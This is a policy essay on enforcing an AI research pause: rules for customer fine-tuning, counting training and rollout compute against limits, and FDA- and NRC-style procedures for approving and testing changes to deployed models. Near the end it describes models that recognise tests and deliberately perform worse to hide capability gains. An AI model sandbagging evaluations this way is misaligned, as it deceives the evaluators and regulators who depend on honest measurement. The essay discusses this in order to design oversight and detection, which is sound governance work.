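**Purpose** is the criterion closest to the aim of the pause, and the MIRI draft's permission for research on particular applications also supports using it. It is also what a provider knows least about. The hospital has no reason to lie, but the accounting firm could truthfully say that it wants to fix bugs and end up with a model that is equally good at repairing training code. A provider can at least compare the declared purpose with the examples and the scoring rule. If a company says it is sorting letters but its scoring rule rewards faster training of a language model, the provider should contact the company.

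**Training method** would be easier to restrict on the simpler services, because providers already sell supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning as separate options and could quickly switch one off. On Tinker or Cortex Training, the provider sees a stream of basic operations and would have to infer the method from their pattern, such as how much text the model generates between updates.

A skilled customer can also get around the rule by having the model attempt each bug fifty times, keeping the attempts that pass the tests and submitting them as ordinary supervised examples. Repeating this a few times achieves part of what reinforcement learning would have done. The AI developer would certainly think of this, though the accounting firm might not. A rule based on training method therefore has to forbid examples that a model wrote and an automatic score selected. It could still allow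 notes that a model drafted and a doctor corrected, because the doctor's corrections are what improve the hospital's model.

Scher's list of possible checks on declared chips includes reviewing training runs for new methods and training data for forbidden improvements. Officials enforcing a pause could use the first check to confirm that customers use only methods that were already in service when the pause began. This would prevent customers from inventing new methods on Tinker without closing the service altogether.

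**Data** rules are attractive because a customer's own records seem to be its own business. They work well for the hospital, although inspectors should not read patients' notes to check compliance, and an automated check inside the provider's system would be better. They give little help in deciding the accounting firm's case. They fail for the AI developer, whose own records include training code, experiment logs and millions of conversations with users. The rule would need a list of excluded material, such as general mathematics and programming problems, text generated by stronger models, and anything about building AI.

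Checking **customer identity** achieves the most for the least effort, and providers already run such checks. Google offers versions of Gemini 4 for cyber defence only to organisations on an approved list, and Google Cloud describes a programme that lets verified organisations use some Claude models with certain cybersecurity restrictions lifted. Providers could use the same kind of check to find out whether a customer develops general-purpose AI. Scher's category of high-risk organisations is a starting definition, since it covers organisations whose legitimate work resembles forbidden research and those with the expertise and resources to do forbidden research.

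That definition would probably catch ResolveAI, and perhaps OpenHands, which is a drawback because both sell useful products. It might also catch university groups that use Tinker to study how to make models safer. Such customers should be able to register a project and fine-tune under supervision. Resellers are another gap, because the provider may not know who their customers are. Google now lets resellers add an anonymous label for the end user to each request, so that it can trace abuse to a particular user. Tuning jobs would need a stricter system that lets a regulator obtain the end user's name.

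When the AI developer is its own customer, identity is the only one of the five rules that gives a clear answer, which is that the developer's jobs should not be treated as customer fine-tuning. The developer chooses the data, runs the training and decides whether the result was within the rules, much as the American government judged its own warheads. Its internal jobs should count as changes to the main model and follow the stricter rule for new weights, even if only fifty employees will use the result.

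**Size** limits are the least intrusive, since the provider doesn't need to know anything about the customer's business. Some already exist for commercial reasons. Amazon accepts at most 20,000 prompts for a reinforcement job on its Nova models, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*. The number of prompts is a poor measure of a job's size, however, because the model may attempt each prompt once or a hundred times. Small jobs can also matter for research. Scher puts the total computation behind about half of the innovations he discusses at only around 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. Size limits therefore work better as a backstop than as the main test.

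The most workable rule would probably depend first on the customer and then on the method. A customer that does not develop general-purpose AI could run supervised and preference jobs on its own data without asking permission, using known methods and, by default, an adapter. The pause would hardly affect the hospital and the insurer. Reinforcement fine-tuning would require a named task and a test of the result, so the accounting firm would face a short delay and might have to accept an agent that works only on its own code. Only registered projects would get early checkpoints and control over the training procedure.

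Drafters would still have to decide whether customers may download the weights of their tuned models. Crusoe and others promise that they can, and this is a large part of what their customers pay for. A provider can screen a tuned model only while hosting it. Once the accounting firm has downloaded its coding agent, nobody else can see what the agent works on or who has trained it further. This hardly matters for the hospital's note-taker, but the regulator should insist that the weights of a strong coding model tuned with reinforcement learning stay with the provider until the pause ends. It should expect complaints from customers who chose an open model in order to own it.

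## Setting a compute limit for permitted training

Even if a compute limit only backs up rules about customers and methods, someone has to choose the number and decide which computation counts towards it. The counting rule can matter as much as the number, because without one, two companies could run the same training job and honestly report totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

### Estimating the size of a job

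The earlier rule of thumb put inference at two FLOP per weight for each token and training at six. The two are a multiplication and an addition. Training costs about four more because it also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. Written out for training, the rule is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for any one token. Many large models consist of specialised blocks and use only a few of them for each token, so a model with a trillion weights might have only 50 billion active. Using the total in the formula would overstate the training compute twentyfold.

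Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 books, takes about 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸, or 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It would take about 330 such jobs to reach 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft starts to require a report and approval. A single job would need about 330 billion tokens, or some 2.5 million books, to reach 10²³ FLOP, above which the draft bans post-training, and few customers own that much text. If a customer trains only an adapter, the software doesn't have to calculate changes to the frozen weights, so training takes closer to four FLOP per weight per token than six.

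The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula and a second method. The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half of peak speed, 10²³ FLOP takes about 56,000 hours on one H100 chip, or a little over two days on 1,000 of them. An inspector can use the second method to check the first without reading any training data. A company that reports a small number of tokens but kept 1,000 chips busy for a month would need to explain the mismatch.

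Neither method is exact. Scher and colleagues allow a week for 16 H100s to reach 10²² FLOP, which is enough only if the chips run at full speed. At half speed they would need about two weeks. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, so it undercounts training on an agent's long transcripts. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. If a pause allowed the same margin, an operator facing a ban at 10²³ FLOP would be wise to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP.

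### The European one-third rule

The guidelines also set the best-known official compute threshold for modified models, which is a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission will normally treat a company that exceeds this threshold when modifying somebody else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

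A third of the compute used to train a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 1,700 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training and about 40 times the total compute that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, so a limit that high would permit almost any training during a pause.

The MIRI draft prohibits training above its limit, but a company may lawfully exceed the European figure. A company that does so must document its changes and its new training data. If the original model was large enough for the AI Act to presume "systemic risk", the company must also notify the authorities and assess the risks of its version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is high so that most fine-tuning brings no such duties.

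| Number | Who it applies to | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the original model's training compute (EU guidelines) | A company that modifies another company's model | It normally becomes the provider of the modified model |
| 10²³ FLOP (EU guidelines) | Developers of models that generate language, or images or video from text | The model normally counts as general-purpose |
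| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | Developers of general-purpose models | The law presumes systemic risk and adds duties |
| 10²² FLOP per run (MIRI draft) | Anyone who trains a model | The run needs a report and approval |
| 10²³ FLOP per run (MIRI draft) | Anyone who trains an existing model further | The run is banned unless an exception applies |

Both texts use the figure 10²³, but for unrelated reasons. In the guidelines, it is the amount of compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, so European practice is not evidence that 10²³ is a safe limit on changes.

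The Commission first proposed a fixed threshold for modifications, at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final guidelines set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute, because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. A company doing the same work on two models could cross a fixed threshold with the large one and stay below it with the small one. That is a fair argument for rules about paperwork, but a pause has a different aim. A relative limit would allow the most further training compute for the models that took the most compute to train, which are usually the most capable. A fixed limit would allow larger models less training data, since 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 330 billion tokens, but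 one ten times larger on only 33 billion.

The one-third rule would cause two more problems in a pause. First, if a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model in the systemic-risk class becomes a third of 10²⁵. For the model in the example, that lowers the threshold fiftyfold, so whether the same training exceeded it would depend on what the developer had chosen to publish. Second, the rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. When the original developer trains its own model further, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute the developer adds, so a developer retraining its own chatbot during a pause would never reach the threshold.

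### Counting text the model generates

In reinforcement learning, the compute total depends on what counts as training. Generating rollouts, the model's attempts at a task, takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. The training software often discards many rollouts, for instance when the model solved a task every time and there was nothing to learn.

Suppose the model generates four tokens for each one it trains on. With *P* active parameters and *T* trained tokens, the training takes 6*PT* FLOP and the rollouts take 2*P* × 4*T*, or 8*PT*. The total is 14*PT*, about 2.3 times the compute for training alone. In general, if the model generates *k* tokens for each trained token, counting the rollouts multiplies the total by 1 + *k*/3.

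Training the model with 50 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP excluding rollouts and 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP including them. Under the MIRI draft, the run would need approval if rollouts were not counted and would be banned if they were.

The draft doesn't settle which total applies, and a lawyer could defend either one. Article II includes reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play" in its definition of a training run. Self-play requires the model to generate output, which suggests that rollouts should count. But generating text doesn't change the weights, and an operator could do it on separate machines, or pay another company to do it, and call it inference. The draft is clearer about numerical precision. It counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a company can't lower its total by switching to lower precision.

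The European guidelines come closer to settling whether rollouts count. To decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the developer must count the computation used to generate private training data, including data it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Rollouts fit this description, though the passage doesn't mention them. For other models, the European Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters, which would probably exclude most rollouts.

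The limit should include the compute used to generate all rollouts for training, including rollouts that someone else generated or that the operator didn't use. Otherwise, operators could get more out of a limited run by generating far more attempts and training only on the best.

Ordinary customer traffic is harder to classify, because an operator such as Cursor can use its customers' requests as training rollouts. If the rule counted all traffic, a popular service would look like a very large training run. The rule could instead count only the answers that the operator scores for training. Operators would then have to record which answers they scored, and an inspector could compare that record with the training logs.

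### Runs, models and companies

A limit on each run is easy to apply because a provider needs to know only about the current job, but it doesn't limit the total compute used over successive runs. An operator could use 9 × 10²² FLOP to train a model, then train the result with the same amount again, and neither run would be large enough to fall under the MIRI draft's ban. Frequent small updates, like the five-hourly ones described earlier, would not even need to be reported. The draft forbids owners to split up clusters of chips to escape monitoring, but its articles on training have no such rule against splitting runs. Even if they did, an operator with an honest reason for frequent updates could say that it wasn't splitting a run.

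A cumulative limit on each model has to count all the training done since the pause began on that model and on the versions it was built from. If 3,300 customers each fine-tune the same base model on 100 million tokens, their jobs total about 10²³ FLOP. But each customer's version has had only 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of added training and has gained nothing from the other jobs, so a regulator who added them together would stop the next customer for no good reason. When somebody fine-tunes an already tuned version, the new job's compute should be added to that version's earlier total.

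Merged models need the same treatment. An operator can train two versions separately and average their weights, and the result may combine what both learned. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all the merged weights. Under the MIRI draft, averaging might not count as a training run, since it isn't obviously a search or learning method.

A compute limit on each model does not account for experiments. A developer could try fifty training recipes, each starting from the deployed model, and release only the best result. The released model's training history would include only one of those runs. The European guidelines leave out exploratory work of this kind because its benefit reaches the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". During a pause, however, those lessons are a large part of what the regulator is trying to prevent.

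The other forty-nine runs would count only if each company had a compute budget. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes a cap on the operations that a researcher or developer may use in a given period, with 10²¹ FLOP a month as an example. That would cover about 33 of the customer's fine-tuning jobs. The budget would have to apply to the customer, because a cloud provider running thousands of jobs would use it up almost immediately. A company could still evade the budget by dividing its work among subsidiaries. And because the budget renews every month, a developer could put 10²³ FLOP into one model in a little over eight years.

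The best arrangement would probably be a limit on the total training compute for each line of descent, with a separate budget for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Tracking these totals shouldn't be difficult, since the European Commission already expects developers whose models start below 10²⁵ FLOP to track compute throughout the model's life, so that they know if later training takes the model over that threshold.

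### Testing 10²³ on a reasoning model

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training an existing model, V3, largely with reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which suggests that the extra training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the draft's proposed limit. But both totals are rounded to one figure, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 × 10²⁴. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the limit would have stopped R1.

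A limit of 10²³ FLOP would let the model with 50 billion active parameters generate about 570 billion tokens during training, if it trained on one in four of them and the compute used to generate them all counted towards the limit. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 averaged 23,000 tokens per attempt on competition mathematics. At that length, the limit would allow about 25 million attempts, or 250 at each of 100,000 problems. If generating rollouts didn't count, it would allow about 58 million.

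That is enough to seriously try to improve a model's reasoning. Even at 10²² FLOP, an operator could make about 2.5 million attempts without asking for approval. The gain would depend on the problems, the scoring and how good the model already was, but the limit may not rule out an update like DeepSeek's "minor" one.

The ban would probably stop the largest reinforcement learning runs, because developers are using more and more compute for this kind of training. Before setting the limit, a regulator should ask developers how much compute their recent runs used, with training and rollouts listed separately.

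### Research that fits under the limit

Scher cites a finding that about half of innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. It comes from Barnett's 2025 study of 36 innovations in pre-training, the first large training run. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the paper that introduced it. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations using no more total compute for each than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

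"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only slightly more than the customer's fine-tuning job. Any limit high enough for ordinary customers' work would also have allowed this research.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any total computation, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model. One of them, ZeRO, spreads training across many chips, and its developers used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. That kind of work would stay below a FLOP limit but might exceed a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters.

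Barnett's study may underestimate the compute that innovations need, because he counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But researchers working under a cap would also waste less compute. Barnett left out post-training, the kind of training a maintenance exemption allows. He thinks innovations there may need even less compute, although this could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

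A good objection to relying heavily on these numbers is that ideas that take little compute to develop may not be the ones that matter. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the scale it treats as the 2025 frontier to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Innovations that help equally at every scale gave less than a tenfold gain altogether. In experiments with small models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found a combined gain of up to 3.5 times from such innovations.

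Researchers limited to small training runs may also fail to recognise a good idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew. A compute limit could leave such an idea unused for years, and that delay would be useful during a pause.

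A compute limit doesn't stop anyone from thinking of new designs. The transformer took little compute to invent, even though its full value appeared only in large models, and a company could test a promising design at scale as soon as the pause ended. A 3.5-fold gain in efficiency would also matter, because a run of 10²³ FLOP could then achieve what previously took 3.5 × 10²³. The limit might slow research more in future. Barnett found that the compute used to develop new innovations was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding those that needed almost none. He still concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

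### Keeping the limit up to date

A regulator would have to revise any fixed limit because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly, with advice from an expert panel. Regulators would lower the limit when a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before.

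Ordinary customers could keep fine-tuning for years under a falling limit. If a regulator cut the limit above which post-training is banned to a third of its previous level every year, to offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the limit would still be about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after seven years, and the customer's job would still be legal. The reporting threshold would have to fall more slowly, or the same customer would need permission in the sixth year. The falling limit would affect large repairs first, because an operator who needs tens of billions of tokens to correct a fault starts much closer to it.

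### What a compute limit can do alone

A compute limit can stop an operator from training an old model on trillions more tokens and calling the result maintenance. Inspectors can check compliance from chip records, and nobody has to judge the operator's motives. The limit also leaves nearly all customers free to fine-tune without asking permission, which would be harder to achieve with a rule based on purpose.

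A compute limit applies equally to repairs and upgrades. With 10²¹ FLOP, an operator can train the example model on about 3.3 billion tokens, whether they are insurance letters or programming problems. A limit low enough to prevent every useful upgrade would also block many repairs, and probably still wouldn't stop research on better methods.

If drafters keep the MIRI draft's numbers, they should make 10²² FLOP the total that a line of descent can receive without approval, instead of the limit for each run. A customer could still run about 330 successive jobs of the size in the example before needing permission. Reinforcement learning should have a lower limit, perhaps 10²¹ FLOP with every rollout counted, which would allow roughly 250,000 long attempts. That figure is as much a guess as the draft's, but a limit set too low at 10²¹ would be easier to correct than one set too high at 10²³,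 because a regulator can raise a limit later but can't remove what a model learned from a run that was legal at the time.

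## Approving changes and checking for capability gains

A compute limit caps how much training a model gets, but somebody still has to decide whether each change may be released, and then check whether it made the model more capable. No published proposal seems to set out a full procedure for this during a research pause. But American regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants have spent decades deciding which changes to devices and plants already in use need their approval. Both let companies make many changes without approval, as long as they record why each one was within the rules.

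### How the FDA sorts software changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a filing called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A manufacturer that later changes the software must file again if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it greatly alters what the device is for. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It covers every software change, whether the manufacturer calls it a patch, a bug fix or a tweak.

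The manufacturer works through four questions:

1. Is the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Is it solely to return the device to the specification of the version the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create a risk of serious harm that the existing safeguards don't control, or require new safeguards against such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job?

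A change that passes question 1 or 2 probably needs no filing. If it passes neither, and the answer to question 3 or 4 is yes, the manufacturer probably needs to file again. If no filing is needed, the manufacturer records its reasoning and releases the change.

Because question 1 includes the word "solely", a bundled update like the vLLM one described earlier, which closes a security hole but probably also speeds up serving, would fail it. Failing wouldn't rule out the update, but the operator would have to go on to the other questions.

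Question 2 is harder to apply to a chat model because it has no written specification for how often it may invent a court case, whereas a drug pump has one for how fast it delivers the drug. When a requirement is missing or ambiguous and the manufacturer has to change the code as a result, the FDA expects the answer to be no. An operator might try to get around this by writing a very generous specification just before the pause. The FDA asks for a careful analysis when a change adds a feature that the cleared specification included but nobody had built. For a pause, it would be safer to define the specification as the model's measured behavior on the first day of the pause.

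The FDA's test for significant effects also covers improvements, so a manufacturer who sets out to significantly improve patients' results will probably have to file. A pause rule could use almost the same test, with "capability" in place of "safety or effectiveness".

The guidance also warns that changes to loosely organised code are more likely to have unintended effects than changes to code in separate modules. A model's weights have no clear modules, which is a good reason never to use question 1 or 2 to approve retraining of the main model, whatever the operator intended.

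### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA has a second method for devices that use AI, which manufacturers may want to update often. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they will have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make each listed change without filing again. The guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

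The FDA designed these plans to support "iterative improvement", which a research pause is meant to prevent, but their form is still useful. An operator could file a plan for weekly updates to its safeguard classifier, stating that each update will only block more requests, that the training uses known methods, and that the operator will test every version on the same set of attacks and harmless requests. Updates that fit the plan could go out the same day, but an update that unblocked a category of request would need its own approval.

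The draft by Scher and colleagues has similar provisions for approved training techniques and pre-approved small modifications, but neither covers a model already in service. Extending both to maintenance is an inference, though a fairly natural one. The operator would then specify the kind of repair in its plan, and the agency would list the approved methods.

### What a nuclear plant may change without asking

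Since 1962 the operators of American nuclear plants have been able to make some changes without prior approval from the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the full text of the current rule, 10 CFR 50.59. Each plant has a safety report that describes its equipment and procedures and analyses possible accidents. The operator may depart from that description without approval unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria.

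Four of the criteria concern "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure. Two others cover new kinds of accident and equipment failures with new results. Another covers changes to the limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last bars an operator from switching to a different method of safety analysis unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that use.

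That last criterion is worth copying, because an operator who could choose a new test set or allow fewer attempts per task could hide a real gain. The pause rule should require approval for changes to the test.

The word "minimal" dates from the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which introduced the present criteria. Under the older wording, a change needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", which could cover almost any increase. The 1999 revision also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" for changes that needed approval, because people confused the need for a review with a finding that the change was unsafe. An AI regulator will have the same problem if operators and newspapers treat every referral as an accusation.

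Plant operators also asked whether they could install and test a modification while waiting for permission to use it. The NRC accepted this if the installation and testing did not themselves need approval, but the operator had to bear the cost if the NRC later refused permission. Under a similar arrangement, engineers could build a new search tool and test it privately during the review. New weights would need approval before the training run started, because the pause restricts training itself.

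The FDA's approach deals better with changes that accumulate. Under the nuclear rule, the safety report used as the baseline includes changes the operator has already made under the rule, so the baseline appears to move, and a long series of minimal increases could add up. The FDA has manufacturers compare each new version of a device with the version the agency last cleared, and file again once the combined effect of the changes is large enough.

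### Seven steps for a deployed model

These rules supply most of a procedure, but neither regulator wrote its rules to prevent improvement. The last column shows which parts come from a source and which are inferred.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The operator registers the weights, harness and settings; an outside evaluator measures the capability baseline | Scher for outside testing; the register is inference |
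| Describe | The operator writes down what will change, why, and what effect it expects | FDA and nuclear rule for the written reasons; the forecast is inference |
| Classify | The operator answers fixed questions about the change | FDA's four questions; rewording them for capability is inference |
| Decide | The change goes out with a notice, waits for approval, or gets a refusal | Nuclear rule for the split between free changes and approvals; the notice is inference |
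| Release | A small share of users gets the change first | Inference |
| Test again | The evaluator compares the new version with the first baseline | FDA for the fixed comparison; Scher for the testing |
| Roll back | The operator restores the last accepted version if the gain is too large | Inference |

Suppose the operator's model invents court cases, and the operator wants to prevent this by adding a tool that looks up every citation before the user sees the answer. The baseline is already on record. In its description of the change, the operator says that the weights will stay the same, invented cases should become rare, and scores on other tasks should not change.

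The classification could use four questions adapted from the FDA's. Does the change only close a security hole or block an attack, without changing the model's ordinary answers? Does it only restore a registered version? Does it fit a plan that the regulator has accepted? Could it make the system more capable on any baseline task? If the answer to any of the first three is yes, the operator could release the change with a notice. The answer to all three is no for the citation tool, and the operator can't rule out a capability gain because the tool might also fetch other pages, so it needs approval.

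The reviewer might approve the tool on the condition that it can access only a legal database. The operator then gives it to 5% of users, and the evaluator repeats the baseline tests. If the model invents fewer cases and its other results haven't changed, the operator gives the tool to everyone. If the model has become better at long research tasks, the tool is probably accessing more than the database. The operator would then withdraw it and find out why.

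When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, the FDA expects it to assess each one separately and all of them together. The manufacturer can immediately release a change that needs no filing if that change works independently of those that need one. Nuclear operators have argued that their regulator should let them evaluate linked changes as one. Doing this for an AI model is reasonable, provided the operator can't use a loss in one capability, such as poetry, to offset a gain in another, such as programming.

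An operator can roll back a harness quickly, but customers may already depend on the new version. Adapters trained on that version would have to be retrained, so the operator shouldn't offer fine-tuning on a version until it has passed the second test. A developer can't recall weights it has published, so all testing of those weights has to come before release.

### An emergency route

An operator can't wait for approval while attackers are using a flaw. The MIRI draft's rules for urgent chip transfers and urgent changes to its limits together suggest a pattern of acting first, reporting afterwards, and letting the change lapse after thirty days unless somebody confirms it. Applying that pattern to patches is an inference. An American rule on handling nuclear material, 10 CFR 70.72 (reproduced by FindLaw), expressly covers computer programs and mentions an expiration date for a change. But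 it requires the evaluation before the change, so it isn't a precedent for patching first.

The route could work like this:

- The operator may release a patch immediately if somebody is exploiting a flaw or has published it.
- The patch may change server software, tighten a classifier, add an instruction or switch off a tool. It may not change the main model's weights.
- Within 24 hours, the operator reports the flaw, the change and the fingerprints of the files before and after.
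- Within seven days, it submits the full description and the results of the baseline tests.
- After 30 days the permission lapses unless the reviewer confirms it.

The times are guesses, apart from the 30 days, which copies the MIRI draft.

If permission for a security patch lapses, removing the patch would reopen the hole. The operator should instead have to replace it with a narrower patch or take the affected feature offline. Reopening a hole because of a reviewer's backlog would be absurd, so if the reviewer simply missed the deadline, the patch should stay in place until there is a decision.

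Operators will be tempted to label ordinary changes as emergencies. The regulator could publish how often each company uses the emergency route, and stop anyone from renewing the same patch under a new name. If an emergency patch turns out to contain an upgrade, the operator should have to remove the upgrade and get a reviewer's agreement before its next few emergency patches. It should still have access to the emergency route, because losing it would leave the operator's users exposed.

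Retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault in its weights can wait for the ordinary approval procedure, because within hours the operator can go back to an older version, block requests on the affected subject or withdraw the model.

### How big a gain a test can detect

Scher suggests testing for unexplained gains mainly when inspectors can see little of the development work, perhaps because governments lack the political will for more intrusive inspections. In the procedure above, the tests also check the operator's own classification. Scher gives no statistics, so the figures here come from the standard formula for a proportion.

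Suppose the baseline consists of 500 tasks and the model solves half of them. The score's standard error, the typical amount it varies by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.2 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.2 points.

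Now suppose the operator releases ten updates that each add a real gain of one point. An evaluator who compares each version with the one before it will usually see nothing unusual. Each update has about a one in twenty chance of showing a gain above 6.2 points, and if one does, a repeat test would usually show a gain below that threshold. After the tenth update, the model solves 60% of the tasks. An evaluator who compares that version with the first baseline has almost a nine in ten chance of seeing a gain above 6.2 points.

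More tasks make smaller gains visible, but the cost rises quickly.

| Tasks in each test | Smallest difference that stands out, near 50% success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point |

One leading model costs an average of $4.14 per programming task, as noted earlier. At that rate, a test of 500 tasks would cost about $2,100, and one of 20,000 would cost about $83,000. A large operator could afford the larger test for a major release, though finding 20,000 good tasks might be harder.

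An easier improvement is to give both versions the same tasks and look only at the ones where their results differ. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, then no longer add noise. If the two versions disagree on 50 of the 500 tasks, a difference of about 2.8 percentage points is already detectable.

A check for significant gains is also easier to pass when the test is small. If a new version scores one point higher on 500 independent tasks, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. A finding of "no significant gain" then reflects the test more than the model, and an operator with a choice would pick the smallest test allowed. The regulator can reverse this incentive by setting a limit, say three points, and requiring the whole plausible range to lie below it. A model that hadn't changed at all would then need about 6,000 tasks to have a 90%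 chance of passing if the two versions' scores were independent. It would need about 1,200 if both versions did the same tasks and their results differed on a tenth of them.

Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. Each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a false gain, so twenty independent tests have about a 40% chance of showing at least one. If a test shows a gain, an evaluator should repeat it on new tasks before anyone stops a release.

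### What the tests can miss

A test that the model has nearly mastered can't show much further improvement. If the baseline score is 97%, it can rise by only three points. Yet a model that goes from failing 3% of tasks to failing 0.5% fails one-sixth as often, which is a large gain for long jobs. The baseline therefore needs to include tasks that the model mostly fails.

Very hard tasks are also more sensitive to small gains. If the first version solved none of 500 tasks and a later one solves six, the difference is statistically significant, although it is only 1.2 points. Near 50% success, the later version would have to solve about 31 more tasks for the difference to be significant. A parallel nuclear rule in CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports* requires approval for a change that makes a sequence of events "risk significant" when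 it wasn't before. The equivalent for a model might be the first time it completes a whole research project unaided. A regulator should want to know about that even if the average score hasn't changed.

Models that recognise a test are harder to evaluate. Comparing the old and new versions still works if both hold back to the same degree, but a new version that recognises tests more often and deliberately does worse on them could hide a real gain. Evaluators can disguise tasks as ordinary requests or look at how the model performs in real use. They can also fine-tune a copy to bring out its abilities, as Scher expects them to do when testing a model's skill at AI research. None of these methods gives an upper limit on a model's abilities, which Scher says nobody can currently establish.

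Better prompting can produce a capability gain without any change to the model. In their notes on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues give the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better on an important test. They want the agency to follow such progress. However, the article lets the agency require tests only of models from declared training, so the agency could not require tests of a deployed model that nobody has trained since the agreement. A maintenance rule would need to allow tests of those models too.

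To find out where a gain came from, the evaluator can keep the original weights and harness and test all four combinations. These scores are invented:

| | Original harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 50% | 58% |
| Updated weights | 51% | 59% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the harness. If the harness's method is already public, refusing the operator's update would achieve little, because customers can build the same harness themselves. The regulator might then do better to lower the limits on training or restrict what the strongest models may be used for. A refusal makes more sense if the method is the operator's own.

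The word "unexplained" is also a problem. Scher points out that researchers can't reliably predict how much capability a given amount of computing power, data or research will produce. Even an approved change may have a surprising result, so a surprise doesn't prove cheating. Requiring the operator to write down its forecast before the test at least gives everyone something to compare the result with. The FDA takes a similar approach. If routine tests of a software change produce unexpected results, the manufacturer has to reconsider its decision not to file. But good test results don't excuse a manufacturer from filing when its own analysis shows that the change could have a significant effect. A pause rule should include both requirements.

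### Who could review, and how fast

The company that makes a change has to classify it first, because nobody else knows enough about it. The FDA and the NRC both accept this but keep the right to inspect the records. The NRC (2021) has guidance for staff who review plant operators' own evaluations. The weakness is that a company can quietly misclassify an upgrade.

Random checks would catch much of that. Suppose a hypothetical operator makes 1,000 changes a month and classifies 980 of them as needing no approval. If 5% of those are misclassified and an inspector examines 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 92%. The other 20 changes go to the regulator. If each takes three days to review, the regulator needs about three full-time reviewers, compared with 150 if it reviewed every change. This is why sorting the changes correctly matters more than the size of the agency.

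An inspector based at the company could do the random checks and move a change to a stricter class. The regulator would approve or reject changes, since an inspector who works beside the engineers may come to share their views. A third group that neither builds models nor depends on the operator for future work should run the baseline tests. Under the MIRI draft, the agency's own officials would run tests at its facilities or in monitored data centres.

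Where the tests run affects the security of both the test tasks and the model weights. If the evaluator sends secret tasks to the operator's servers, the operator can read them in its logs and train on them later. If the operator gives the evaluator the weights instead, thieves have another place to steal them from. The best compromise is probably to run the tests in a locked room in the operator's data centre, on machines that the evaluator controls.

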